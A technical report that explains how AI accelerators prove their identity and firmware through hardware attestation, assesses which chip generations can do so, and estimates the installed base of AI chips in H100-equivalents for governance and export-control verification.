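# How much of the world's installed AI computing power can prove its identity in hardware

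## What it means for a chip to attest in hardware

Hardware attestation lets a computer chip prove to a remote party which chip it is and what firmware it is running. Firmware is the low-level code that starts a chip and manages its basic functions. The chip signs a statement of these facts with a secret key, and anyone with the right public information can check the signature. A bank might require such a statement before its server transacts with an unfamiliar machine, and a hospital might require one before it sends out patient records. People who work on AI policy are interested in using attestation to keep track of AI accelerators, the specialized processors that data centers use to train and run AI models. Only some accelerators leave the factory with such a key.

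The key belongs in hardware because software reports are easy to fake. Any server can list the model names and serial numbers of its chips, but whoever controls the server also controls the program that writes the list. Attestation relies instead on a part of the chip that the operator cannot rewrite. This hardware root of trust consists of the fixed circuits, boot code and secrets on which every later security check depends. Nothing beneath it can check it. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, uses the term for components that somebody else has to vouch for because no evidence about them exists. In practice, the manufacturer usually vouches for them.

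### From the factory to the signed report

The manufacturer gives each chip its own private key, called the device identity key. Only the holder of the private key can produce a signature with it, and anyone with the matching public key can check that signature. Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways of getting the private key into the chip. The manufacturer can generate it on outside equipment and copy it in, which requires every machine that handles the key to keep it secret. The chip can also generate the key internally and never release it. In that case, the manufacturer has to make sure that the public key it collects came from that chip, because an attacker could otherwise substitute their own. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes how Nvidia burns each H100's private key into fuses on the chip and destroys all other copies during manufacturing.

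The manufacturer then issues a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a genuine chip. A verifier, whoever checks the chip's statements, needs to store only the manufacturer's public key to recognize every chip the manufacturer has certified. A verifier who cares about particular chips can instead keep a list of their public keys and trust only those chips. A regulator with a register of exported chips would probably want both the manufacturer's key and a list of individual keys.

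Each time the chip starts, it takes measurements. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of firmware or settings: a number of fixed length, computed from the code, that comes out differently if even one bit of the code changes. The order of events matters here. The permanent boot code runs first, hashes the next piece of firmware, stores the result, and only then lets that firmware run. That firmware hashes whatever comes after it, and so on upward. By the time any piece of firmware is running, its own hash already sits where it cannot alter it. Many designs also chain the entries, so that each new value depends on the old one:

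m_new = H(m_old ‖ H(next piece of firmware))

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings of bits end to end. Later code can add to such a record but cannot return it to an earlier state.

To request a report, the verifier sends the chip a nonce, a random number it has not used before. The chip combines the nonce with its measurements, signs them together, and returns them with the certificates. The signed nonce shows that the chip produced the report after the request. A signed timestamp could also show that the report is recent, but many protected environments have no reliable clock, and with a nonce only the verifier has to keep time. In some designs, the identity key certifies a second key, the attestation key, which signs the reports. An H100 derives its attestation key at each full reset.

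The *SPDM Specification*, from the industry association DMTF, defines a common format for these messages and sets out how one component requests another's certificates and measurements. Version 1.4 was released in May 2025, with contributors from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Intel and Alibaba, among others. Contributing to the specification does not mean that a company's AI chips implement it.

### A worked exchange

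Suppose a verifier in Washington wants to check one accelerator in a data center abroad. The chip has a signing key *sk*, a stored measurement *m*, and a certificate *C*.

1. The verifier draws a random nonce *n* and sends it. Nvidia's procedure for the H100 requires at least 128 bits, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ different values, so nobody can prepare answers in advance.
2. The chip computes the signature *s* = Sign(*sk*, *n* ‖ *m*) and returns *n*, *m*, *s* and *C*.
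3. The verifier confirms that the returned nonce matches the one it sent, and that *s* is valid under the public key in *C*.
4. It follows the chain of certificates from *C* up to the manufacturer's root certificate, and looks up whether the manufacturer has revoked any certificate on the way.
5. It compares *m* with the reference value, the hash that the manufacturer has published for that version of the firmware.

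If every check passes, the verifier can conclude that whoever holds this chip's key signed a report after the verifier sent *n*, and that the report contains an approved measurement. The strength of that conclusion depends on what an attacker has been able to do.

The system handles altered firmware best. If the operator installs a modified version, the boot code hashes it before it runs, and the result differs from the reference value. If the operator replaces that hash with the correct one while the report is in transit, the signature no longer matches the contents. An old manufacturer release with a flaw discovered later needs a separate defense. The verifier can refuse outdated reference values. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also describes rollback protection, in which the chip compares the firmware's version number with a value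 in secure memory and rejects versions that are too old.

An operator might instead record a good answer, alter the firmware, and play the recording back the next time the verifier sends a request. This fails because the old signature covers the old nonce. Nertney explains that Nvidia's verification service also stores each nonce for 24 hours and rejects a repeat for the same device. But while the nonce shows that the signature is recent, the signed measurements may date from the last time the chip started. A chip that booted in March can return March's hashes under a September signature, which gives little evidence of what has happened to the chip in between.

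Anyone who extracts *sk* can run the whole exchange on an ordinary laptop, without an accelerator, by signing each new nonce together with a measurement from the manufacturer's public list. The exchange does not reveal the fraud, because the signature is valid, the certificate is genuine, and the measurement matches. The only remedy is revocation, which has to wait until somebody notices the fraud, perhaps because responses under one identity have come from two places. Revocation also disqualifies the original chip. If the manufacturer's own certificate-signing key leaked, an attacker could even certify chips that do not exist.

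An operator can also cheat more easily, without a stolen key, by forwarding a question meant for one chip to a genuine chip in another room and passing back the reply. The reply is authentic, but it comes from the wrong chip. Birkholz and colleagues therefore require a secure association between the evidence and the device it describes. A verifier who knows which public key to expect can detect a substituted chip, but cannot tell whether the expected chip has moved.

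### Four levels of ability

Chips differ in how much of this they can do. Four levels separate them.

| Level | What the chip has | What an outsider can learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Signed boot only | A start-up process that runs only firmware signed by the maker | Nothing that the outsider can check |
| 2. Device identity key | A private key unique to the chip, with a certificate from the maker | Which chip it is, if the maker provides a way to ask |
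| 3. Signed reports in ordinary operation | Reports of identity and measurements while the chip does its normal work | Which chip it is and what firmware it started with |
| 4. Full confidential computing | A protected environment that covers the main processor, the accelerator and the links between chips | The same, and that the operator cannot read the work inside |

Signed boot and attestation both involve the manufacturer's signature on firmware, but only attestation produces a statement that an outsider can verify. With signed boot, the chip checks the signature internally and blocks unauthorized code, which protects its owner from tampering. Nvidia has authenticated the firmware on its data-center chips since the V100, but it added an on-chip root of trust with measured and attested boot only with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

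A software update cannot easily raise a chip from level 1 to level 2. The update could add code to hash the firmware and format a report, but the chip also needs its own key, stored where the operator cannot read it. If the manufacturer ships a key inside the update, every chip gets the same one. If each chip generates its own key and keeps it in ordinary storage, the operator can probably read it out and copy it. Petrie and Aarne find that firmware and software changes are the fastest to deploy but can use only the hardware security the device already has. Some chips may have protected storage that their makers have never used for this purpose, so each chip family has to be checked separately.

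Level 2 covers chips that hold a certified key, even if the key is hard to use. The maker may have released no tool for requesting reports, or may allow them only in a special mode. Level 3 is what matters for auditing a fleet of working chips, because these chips sign reports during ordinary operation, without the owner having to reconfigure the machine or interrupt customers.

Level 4 serves a different purpose, which is to protect data while a computer works on it. Companies routinely encrypt data in storage and on the network, but a computer normally has to decrypt data to process it, and the machine's operator can then read it. Confidential computing prevents this by running the work in a protected hardware environment that the operator cannot read and whose state a customer can verify through attestation. The accelerator cannot do this alone. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper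 GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) specifies a main processor with Intel's or AMD's own protections for virtual machines. Traffic between the processor and the accelerator also needs protection. Either software encrypts the data and passes it through unprotected memory, or the hardware encrypts the connection, which requires support at both ends. The customer therefore has several devices to check. Intel (2026) offers a service that attests the processor's protected environment and Nvidia's accelerators in a single procedure, so the verifier need not be the company that made the accelerator.

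All of this requires confidential-computing mode, a setting on Nvidia's chips that is normally off. Levels 3 and 4 are therefore separate abilities. Both need the identity key of level 2, but neither needs the other. Hopper chips can run confidential computing and sign reports in that mode. But Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's service for monitoring data-center chips, offers attestation only for the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. According to Nvidia's installation guide, that attestation applies to systems with confidential-computing mode off, and the service supports Hopper chips without attestation. A chip can also sign reports about itself in a server whose main processor lacks the protections that confidential computing requires. Counting only level 4 would miss such machines, and treating level 4 as proof of level 3 would include Hopper chips that cannot send this service signed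 reports in their usual state.

### Why governance proposals want the ability

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, above all to China. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argues that exporters and Commerce Department officials cannot reliably tell who holds exported chips or how they use them. It describes a reported case in which a smuggler used a Malaysian shell company to buy 2,400 AI chips. The chips stayed in a Malaysian data center long enough to satisfy inspectors, then went to China. If the chips had held identity keys, an inspector could have recorded the keys during the visit and checked the chips against that record a month later.

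Because an answer alone would not reveal that a chip had moved, CNAS proposes timing its reply to a "ping" from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. The signal must travel both ways, so a signed reply that arrives in 10 milliseconds must come from a chip no more than 1,500 kilometers from the server. The timing is meaningful only with attestation, because without a key any nearby computer could send the reply. A smuggler who forwarded the ping to a distant chip would only add to the delay, but one who copied the chip's key could use a laptop beside the server to answer for a chip on another continent.

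The second attraction of attestation is that it lets outsiders check a chip's firmware. Several proposals would have chips keep records or enforce rules, such as requiring a periodic license to keep operating or limiting how many other chips they can connect to at high speed. These rules do little if the owner can quietly replace the firmware that applies them. A signed measurement would show an outsider whether the approved version had loaded.

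An attestation report covers a chip and its firmware, but not who is using the chip or for what. It does not show whose account rented the machine, and ordinary firmware measurements cannot be used to tell a weather model from a chatbot. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats workload reporting as a separate mechanism with its own unsolved problems, alongside location checks and checks on which chips are connected to each other. A genuine chip may also be unauthorized. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to admit only its own laptops to its network, and not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. Similarly, a smuggled accelerator with untouched firmware would pass every check in the worked exchange unless the verifier also had a record of where it was supposed to be.

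A matching measurement confirms that the firmware is the code the manufacturer released, but it doesn't show whether that code does what the manufacturer claims. Petrie and Aarne point out that auditors may find it hard to verify how firmware behaves on a proprietary chip. If a chip stops responding, it may have been smuggled or it may have broken down.

How reliable the key is depends on who might attack it. CNAS cautions that commercial protections of this sort are not usually designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access, and Nertney says sophisticated physical attacks are outside the scope of the H100's defenses. In export enforcement, however, the attacker may be a government that owns the chip and has a laboratory where it can open it. A chip that can attest, at any of the levels above, may therefore still not be secure enough for a treaty or a strict export rule.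 The number of chips that can attest is an upper limit on the number that could be used for such purposes.

### Installed base and H100-equivalents

Governments cannot rely on new chip designs alone, because old chips stay in use, so much depends on what the chips already in data centers can do. Petrie and Aarne estimated in 2025 that new governance hardware would take 1 to 4 years to reach all leading accelerator designs, and that older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for frontier AI development. The full transition would therefore take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts work.

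The installed base is the stock of chips that manufacturers have delivered and that remain in service. Nobody publishes a count of these chips, so this report uses cumulative sales instead. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates deliveries in its public database *AI Chip Sales*, so the figures may include some chips that are not yet running. They also include chips that have been retired, but the resulting error is probably small because sales have grown so quickly. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If growth held steady at that rate, chips more than three years old would make up about 1/2.5³, or 6%, of all the computing power ever sold.

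Adding up different kinds of chips requires a common unit. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, measured by peak dense 8-bit operations per second. "Dense" excludes the higher speeds that some chips reach by skipping zeros, and AI developers now widely use 8-bit numbers. Dividing another chip's peak rate by the H100's converts it to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* puts sales of the A100, the H100's predecessor, at 226,324 in the second quarter of 2022 and counts them as 71,362 H100-equivalents, or about 0.32 each. Real performance can differ from these peak rates.

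The capable share is the fraction of installed computing power in chips that meet a given level of attestation ability. It can differ noticeably from the fraction of chips that meet that level. In a fleet of 100 H100s and 100 A100s, where only the H100s meet the level, half of the chips are capable, but they hold 76% of the computing power.

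## How the number of installed chips is estimated

No public register of AI chips exists. Nvidia, Google and other designers seldom publish how many chips they have shipped, and most large buyers do not disclose how many they own. However, listed companies must report their revenue, and journalists and analysts report prices. Epoch AI uses figures like these to estimate the number of chips in its sales database.

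### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the calculation for each company. For Nvidia, it amounts to one formula for each chip model in each quarter:

N = R × h × s / p

Here N is the number of chips, R is Nvidia's revenue from data-center computing products, h is the fraction of that revenue that comes from hardware, s is the model's share of the hardware revenue, and p is the average amount Nvidia receives per chip.

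R is Nvidia's revenue from computing products, which its accounts report separately from networking equipment. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, it was $102.3 billion. Epoch AI sets h, the share of this revenue that comes from hardware, at 95% to 99%, because a little comes from software and cloud services.

Estimating the share s takes more judgment because Nvidia does not consistently break down its sales by model. Its executives do describe the mix when they present quarterly results. For example, Blackwell chips brought in $11 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025, about a third of data-center revenue. The next quarter, they brought in nearly 70% of computing revenue. The rest of the estimate relies on launch dates and similar remarks.

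Epoch AI takes a range for the price p from press and analyst reports. For the H100 and its upgraded version, the H200, the range for 2024 is $25,000 to $32,000. Nvidia sells some chips on their own and others inside complete servers. By one estimate, an eight-chip H100 server costs about 38% more than the chips in it. Epoch AI does not know exactly how many chips Nvidia sells each way, so it makes the price ranges wide enough to allow for both.

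Because several inputs are ranges, Epoch AI runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value for each uncertain input, calculates N, and repeats this many times. The median result is the estimate, and the middle 90% of results form the interval around it. Epoch AI notes that most of these intervals extend from the median by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Nvidia's fiscal quarters don't match calendar quarters, so Epoch AI then spreads the chips over the calendar by assuming a constant rate of sales within each period.

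One example is the H20, a slower Hopper-generation chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export rules. Reuters reported analysts' estimates that Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in 2024 for over $12 billion. Dividing $12 billion by $12,000 a chip also gives a million.

The formula reaches nearly the same number from Nvidia's accounts. Epoch AI puts the H20's share of revenue at about 13% and its average 2024 price at about $12,200. With 97% of revenue from hardware, the fiscal year to January 2025 gives:

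N = $102.3 billion × 0.97 × 0.13 / $12,200 ≈ 1.06 million

Epoch AI's quarterly table gives 962,746 H20s for calendar year 2024, which is lower mainly because it leaves out January 2025. The estimate depends heavily on the price, since $12 billion would buy 1.2 million chips at $10,000 each but only 800,000 at $15,000. The match with the analysts' figure of one million is also weaker support than it looks, because Epoch AI based its price range partly on the same Reuters report. But an H20 counts as only about 0.15 of an H100, so an error of 200,000 chips would change the world total by 30,000 H100-equivalents.

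### Companies that do not sell their chips, or do not report the sales

Google had no chip sales revenue to base an estimate on, because through 2025 it kept its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the AI accelerators it designs, for its own data centers. Epoch AI instead estimates how much Google paid Broadcom, which turns its designs into finished chips. Broadcom reported $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2024 fiscal year and said that 65% to 70% of such revenue came from custom accelerators. After subtracting the roughly $1 billion that Meta spent with Broadcom, Epoch AI attributes $7 billion to $7.5 billion to Google.

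TPUs have no published price, so Epoch AI estimates one by adding up what each TPU model costs to make, including the silicon, memory, packaging and power components, and then applying Broadcom's likely profit margin. If the margin is 60%, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $1,000 / (1 − 0.6) = $2,500.

The result depends heavily on which TPU models Broadcom was making at the time. A billion dollars would buy about 370,000 v5e chips at $2,700 each, or 74,000 H100-equivalents. It would buy only about 244,000 of the newer v6e chips at $4,100 each, but these provide about 226,000 H100-equivalents, three times as many. Google discloses little about the mix, so Epoch AI relies largely on conversations with experts. In January 2026, those experts persuaded Epoch AI that Google moves to new models faster than it had assumed. Epoch AI then raised its estimate of total TPU computing power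 by 36% and its estimate of the number of chips by only 5%, according to its *Changelog* (2026).

AMD sells its Instinct AI chips openly but reports their revenue together with that of its ordinary server processors. The most reliable figure comes from AMD, which said that Instinct sales passed $5 billion in 2024. Epoch AI estimates how those sales were split among quarters and chip models, but it has less information for 2025.

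For Huawei, Epoch AI weighs other analysts' counts of Ascend chips instead of using a revenue model. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 chips, while the US Commerce Department put the figure at 200,000, perhaps because it counted only chips made entirely within China's supply chain. Epoch AI settled on 800,000, mainly because SemiAnalysis gave far more detail. It warns against taking its intervals for Huawei's unit counts too literally.

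### Totals by chip family

Adding up the quarterly rows in the January 2026 version of Epoch AI's table gives these totals:

| Chip family | Period covered | Chips (millions) | H100-equivalents (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 and A800 | February 2022 to the end of 2023 | 1.02 | 0.32 |
| Nvidia Hopper (H100, H200, H800, H20) | Late 2022 to October 26, 2025 | 5.92 | 4.65 |
| Nvidia Blackwell (B200, B300) | Late 2024 to October 26, 2025 | 2.54 | 6.41 |
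| Google TPU | Late 2022 to November 2, 2025 | 5.66 | 3.10 |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | January 2024 to December 2025 | 3.50 | 1.88 |
| AMD Instinct | January 2024 to September 2025 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Huawei Ascend | January 2024 to December 2025 | 1.25 | 0.71 |
| Total | | 20.68 | 18.08 |

The A800 and H800 are versions of the A100 and H100 that Nvidia made for China. Trainium and Inferentia are Amazon's own AI chips.

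The families rank very differently in the two right-hand columns. Google's TPUs outnumbered the Blackwell chips Nvidia had sold by more than two to one, but had less than half their total computing power. The A100 family made up about 5% of the chips and 2% of the computing power.

The periods also end on different dates, because the companies close their books at different times. The counts for Amazon and Huawei include all of 2025, while AMD's stops in September and Nvidia's in late October. This slightly understates the totals for Nvidia, AMD and Google relative to those for Amazon and Huawei.

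### Checks against the companies' own figures

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provided a rare check on these estimates in late 2025, when he disclosed that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwell chips through October, excluding sales to China. His slide showed 6 million Blackwells because it counted the two pieces of silicon in each package separately. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million H100s and H200s and 2.54 million Blackwells over the same period, which is about 8% too high for Hopper and 15% too low for Blackwell.

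The Hopper figure is not a fully independent test, because Epoch AI chose its price assumptions partly to fit it. Huang also said that the 4 million chips had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI's split of Nvidia's revenue assigns about $126 billion to Hopper, which would mean 5 million chips at that price, so Epoch AI assumed somewhat higher prices. In January 2026 it corrected a programming error that had made its 2024 and 2025 prices too high. The correction raised the Hopper estimate above Nvidia's figure, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions again, and the total hardly changed.

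The Blackwell gap matters more for computing power, because each Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100s. Using Huang's round numbers in place of the model's would take about 0.3 million H100-equivalents off the Hopper total and add about 1.2 million to Blackwell, a net gain of close to 0.9 million, or 5% of the world total. That assumes the missing Blackwells are as powerful as the rest. Epoch AI suggests that Nvidia may have sold more of the cheaper, slower versions than the model includes. The average Blackwell would then be less powerful than in the model, and the shortfall in computing power would be smaller.

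Amazon's disclosure led to a much larger correction. Epoch AI first estimated that Amazon had deployed 2.5 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025. On February 5, 2026, Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed", and Epoch AI adopted that figure in March. Each Trainium2 counts as about two-thirds of an H100, so the change lowers Amazon's total from 1.88 million to about 1.14 million H100-equivalents, and the world total from 18.08 million to 17.34 million.

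Epoch AI is still least confident in its total for Amazon. "Landed" could mean delivered or running, and the evidence on Amazon's older chips is consistent with anywhere from 200,000 to a million in 2024. The table uses a million, but with 200,000, Amazon's total would be just under 1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also left out the newest model, Trainium3, for lack of evidence, although the bank Morgan Stanley had forecast production of about 180,000 in 2025.

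### Later figures

Epoch AI has continued to update the database, most recently on November 24, 2026, and sales have been growing fast enough to date the January table quickly. Nvidia's count there includes less than a month of the last quarter of 2025. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart from a data-graphics site, gives sales for the full quarter: 2.96 million H100-equivalents for Nvidia, 976,000 for Google, 226,000 for AMD, 221,000 for Amazon and 132,000 for Huawei. It defines the unit as Epoch AI does, and its Huawei figure matches the one in Epoch AI's table. Substituting the full quarter for the partial one, and using Amazon's disclosed count, gives the following totals in millions of H100-equivalents:

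| Maker | January 2026 table | Through December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 11.38 | 13.62 |
| Google | 3.10 | 3.77 |
| Amazon | 1.88 | 1.14 |
| AMD | 1.02 | 1.24 |
| Huawei | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Total | 18.08 | 20.48 |

These figures agree with Epoch AI's rounded ones. Its methodology gives a cumulative total of about 20 million, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's TPUs at almost 4 million (interval 3.1 million to 4.5 million). Epoch AI has also added Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer that sold about 135,000 of its main AI chip in 2024 and 2025. Each is equivalent to roughly a quarter of an H100, so they add only about 35,000 H100 equivalents.

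Blackwell chips probably accounted for nearly all of Nvidia's increase. In the part of October that the January table covers, Hopper chips made up 3% of the computing power Nvidia sold. If that share held for the rest of the quarter, Blackwell chips totaled about 8.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

Growth in 2026 has been larger still. Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter alone. These had the computing power of 2 million H100s, twice that of the previous quarter's shipments. The two quarters together came to about 3 million H100-equivalents, nearly as much as the January table records for the three years to November 2025. Some of these TPUs may not have gone to Google, because Google and Broadcom had decided to start selling them to outside customers such as Anthropic. Worldwide,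 computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page. Companies had sold about 16 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2025, so growth at that rate would bring the total to roughly 42 million a year later. None of the growth through July 2026 came from Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, because Nvidia had not yet recorded any Rubin sales, according to Epoch AI.

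### What the totals leave out

These totals include delivered chips that are not yet running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in operation. The estimate assumes that chips take one quarter to come online, and a longer delay would lower the number in operation. The idle chips would be the most recent ones, mostly Blackwells and new TPUs.

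Other chips have been retired. Epoch AI estimates that chips typically last 3 to 6 years, so some of those sold in 2022 may already be out of service.

The Nvidia data begin in 2022, although Nvidia first shipped the A100 in June 2020. The highest quarterly figure for the A100 is about 226,000 chips, in the second quarter of 2022. If Nvidia had sold that many in each of the six quarters before 2022, the table would be missing about 1.4 million A100s. That is probably an upper limit, because Nvidia's data-center business was smaller then. Including them would more than double the A100 total but add only 0.43 million H100-equivalents, about 2.5% of the world total. The data also omit Nvidia's V100 and other older chips. For AMD, Amazon and Huawei, the data begin in 2024. Epoch AI judges that these companies made less than 10% of the chips then and an even smaller share earlier.

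Some current products are also absent. Epoch AI treats sales of the L40, a less powerful Nvidia data-center chip, as zero but does not subtract the revenue from them, so L40s appear in the table as extra H100s. One analyst forecast L40 sales of $2 billion to $3 billion for 2023. At that year's H100 price, that revenue would add about 65,000 to 98,000 nonexistent H100s to the count.

Gaming cards are out of scope, although some people use them for AI work. Nvidia earns close to 90% of its revenue from data centers, and gaming cards are less suitable for large AI jobs, so Epoch AI considers the omission minor. It also leaves out several smaller makers of AI chips:

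- Meta has deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own MTIA chips, most of them probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's power.
- Intel aimed to sell 200,000 to 250,000 of its Gaudi3 chips in 2025, each roughly equal to an H100 on paper, but probably fell short.
- Microsoft, Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova have published little about their volumes.

Epoch AI thinks the chip makers it omits together account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power, though it describes its research on most of them as limited and shallow. If their share were close to 10%, it would be larger than AMD's and about the same as Amazon's and Huawei's combined.

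### Counts built from named clusters

The other way to count chips is to list the machines that contain them. State of AI Report's *Compute Index* (2026), part of an annual review of the AI industry, tracks Nvidia chips by operator and labels each group as deployed, being installed or only announced. Its entries come from company filings, press releases and the Top500 ranking of supercomputers. The counts are exact for publicly funded machines, such as Leonardo, a supercomputer in Italy with 13,824 A100s in its main section.

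Most of the world's chips do not appear on such a list. The Hopper clusters in State of AI Report's *Compute Index Sources* (2026, cutoff October 1) total about 486,000 chips, or 12% of the 4 million that Nvidia says it shipped outside China. The A100 clusters total about 44,000, or 5% of the A100s in Epoch AI's table. Some A100s have been retired, but these shares are low mainly because the big cloud companies do not publish how many chips they have. For instance, Google, Amazon and Microsoft all rent out Blackwell chips, but the index lists their counts as undisclosed. Its chip counts also exclude TPUs, Trainium and all other non-Nvidia accelerators.

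Counting planned chips as installed could also make the total too high. The index lists 260,000 chips for South Korea and up to 600,000 for Humain, a Saudi company, but nearly all of these are planned, and it keeps them separate from deployed chips. It also avoids counting a cluster once for its owner and again for the company that rents it.

Other lists have wider coverage. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers more than 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. Epoch AI also tracks large data centers site by site, including some that use Amazon's chips. However, estimating a total from the visible sites is risky.

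Epoch AI's first published estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips was 2.5 million, but the true number was 1.4 million. The estimate was extrapolated from two large data centers, in Indiana and Mississippi, that Amazon had built for the AI developer Anthropic. Satellite images and company statements indicated that these sites held about a million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, which was a reliable minimum. To estimate the total, Epoch AI had to guess that the two sites held 70% to 85% of the Trainium2 chips Anthropic used, and that Anthropic used 60% to 90% of all Trainium2 chips. A model built on these guesses gives a range of 1.3 million to 2.7 million, with the true number near the bottom.

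Cluster lists can show who has the chips and where, which sales data cannot. For example, the index lists 550,000 Blackwell chips, or about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, at SpaceX's Colossus 2 data center in Tennessee, based on a post by Elon Musk. An inspector would need a list of this kind to request signed reports from the world's chips. Sales data are more useful for estimating how many chips could produce these reports, because a chip's ability to do so depends first on its model.

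## Nvidia's A100 and older chips

The A100 was Nvidia's main data-center chip from 2020 until the H100 overtook it in 2023. It belongs to the Ampere generation, as does the A800, a version for China with slower links between chips. Both run only firmware that Nvidia has signed. Owners have no general way to get a signed report from the chip, although at least some A100s apparently left the factory with an identity key.

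### Signed boot and the separate security chip

The V100, the A100's predecessor, authenticates its firmware with AES, a common cipher, according to Nertney. AES uses the same secret key to create and check the authentication data, so the V100 must contain that key. But Nvidia distributes the same firmware files to many customers, so the chips presumably share the key, and a shared key cannot distinguish one chip from another. The V100 therefore reaches only level 1, signed boot. Nvidia also began encrypting the firmware with the T4, a smaller chip from 2018, to make it harder for attackers to search for flaws.

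The A100 is a GPU (graphics processing unit), the type of chip that Nvidia sells as an AI accelerator. According to the product brief for the 80-gigabyte A100 card (NVIDIA, 2022), the root of trust inside the GPU starts only authentic firmware, accepts only authentic updates and prevents a return to older versions. The owner can also block updates that come through the host server, but has to renew the block after every reset. None of these functions produces a report for outsiders, and the brief's feature table lists "No" for firmware attestation by the GPU. On this evidence, the A100 is at level 1 too.

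Some A100 cards have a second security chip beside the GPU, a small microcontroller called the CEC1712. It checks the GPU's firmware memory before allowing the GPU to start. It also adds firmware attestation, firmware updates that bypass the server's operating system, and the ability to revoke a compromised signing key.

PNY's sales page *Data Center Class Reliability* lists the CEC1712 as a feature of the A100, but not every card has one. Nvidia ran short of the part and told customers in *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC* that six Ampere cards, including the 80-gigabyte A100, would also be sold without it. Nvidia expected the GPU's own protections to be enough for most buyers, and advised only customers with special regulatory requirements or high security standards to review the change.

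An owner can tell the two versions apart by the part number on the back of the card or with Nvidia's standard command-line tool. Nobody outside Nvidia knows how many of each it sold. The server maker Lenovo's catalog gave only one 80-gigabyte card its own part number, the one without the security chip. Lenovo Press also notes that customers can mix the two versions in the same server when they add cards.

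Many large clusters use A100 modules on a shared board instead of separate cards. Nvidia's *DGX A100 System Firmware Update Container Version 26.2.1*, the firmware package for its eight-GPU server, includes code for a CEC1712 on the tray that holds the GPUs and for another security chip on the motherboard. Its sample printout shows eight A100s but only one security chip for the tray. A signature from that chip would identify the tray, and someone could replace a module on it without changing the key. The same package has firmware for the A800, which suggests that A800 servers are built the same way.

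The level that a card with a CEC1712 reaches is harder to determine. Nvidia's brief lists firmware attestation but does not describe a certificate for the chip's key or a way for an outsider to request a report. In some of Nvidia's newer systems, external security chips hold private keys with certificates that lead back to Nvidia. If the CEC1712 has such a key, the card reaches level 3, because nothing in the brief ties its attestation to a special mode. The key would belong to the security chip, not the GPU. The two normally stay together on a single card, but someone with the right tools could separate them.

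### Whether a firmware update could add an identity

The A100 already has a hardware root of trust, which it uses to check firmware. But it may not be able to prove its identity, even with a firmware update.

An identity key shipped inside a firmware update would be the same on every chip, so anyone who extracted it once could impersonate all of them. If each chip generated its own key instead, the key would have to be stored securely while the power was off. The obvious place on an A100 card is the 8-megabit memory chip that holds the firmware, but that chip is outside the GPU, where someone with physical access can read it.

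An update also cannot change the first boot instructions, which are built into the silicon. If those instructions check signatures but take no measurements, measurement can begin only with the first piece of replaceable firmware. An attacker who finds a flaw in that piece could take control and report false hashes for everything that follows. Signed boot and rollback protection limit this risk, but neither protects against a flaw that Nvidia has not yet found.

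Even a well-protected key would need a certificate from Nvidia. In the factory, Nvidia handles the chip itself and can record its public key. Years later, a certificate request would reach Nvidia through the operator's server, and an operator could generate a key on a laptop and claim that it came from an A100. Without some record from the factory, Nvidia could not distinguish that key from one held by a real A100.

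All three difficulties look different if each chip already contains its own secret, *s*, which only signed firmware can read. An update could then derive a signing key from it:

k = KDF(s, "attestation")

KDF is a key derivation function, a calculation that turns one secret into another without revealing the first. The chip would calculate the same *k* each time it started, so it would not need to store the key outside the GPU. Chips with different secrets would have different keys. If Nvidia had recorded *s*, it could calculate each chip's public key and certify it without relying on the operator. Otherwise, an inspector could put each GPU into a trusted machine, install the update and write down the public key. This would be possible for one cluster but slow for a million chips.

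This method would still be weaker than a design with attestation built in from the start. Any signed firmware that can read *s* can also calculate *k*, so a flaw in one version could expose the key permanently. In a purpose-built design, the fixed boot code can combine the secret with a hash of the next piece of firmware, so that altered firmware gets a different key, and then block access to the secret until the next reset. If the A100's boot code lacks this step, an update could not add it.

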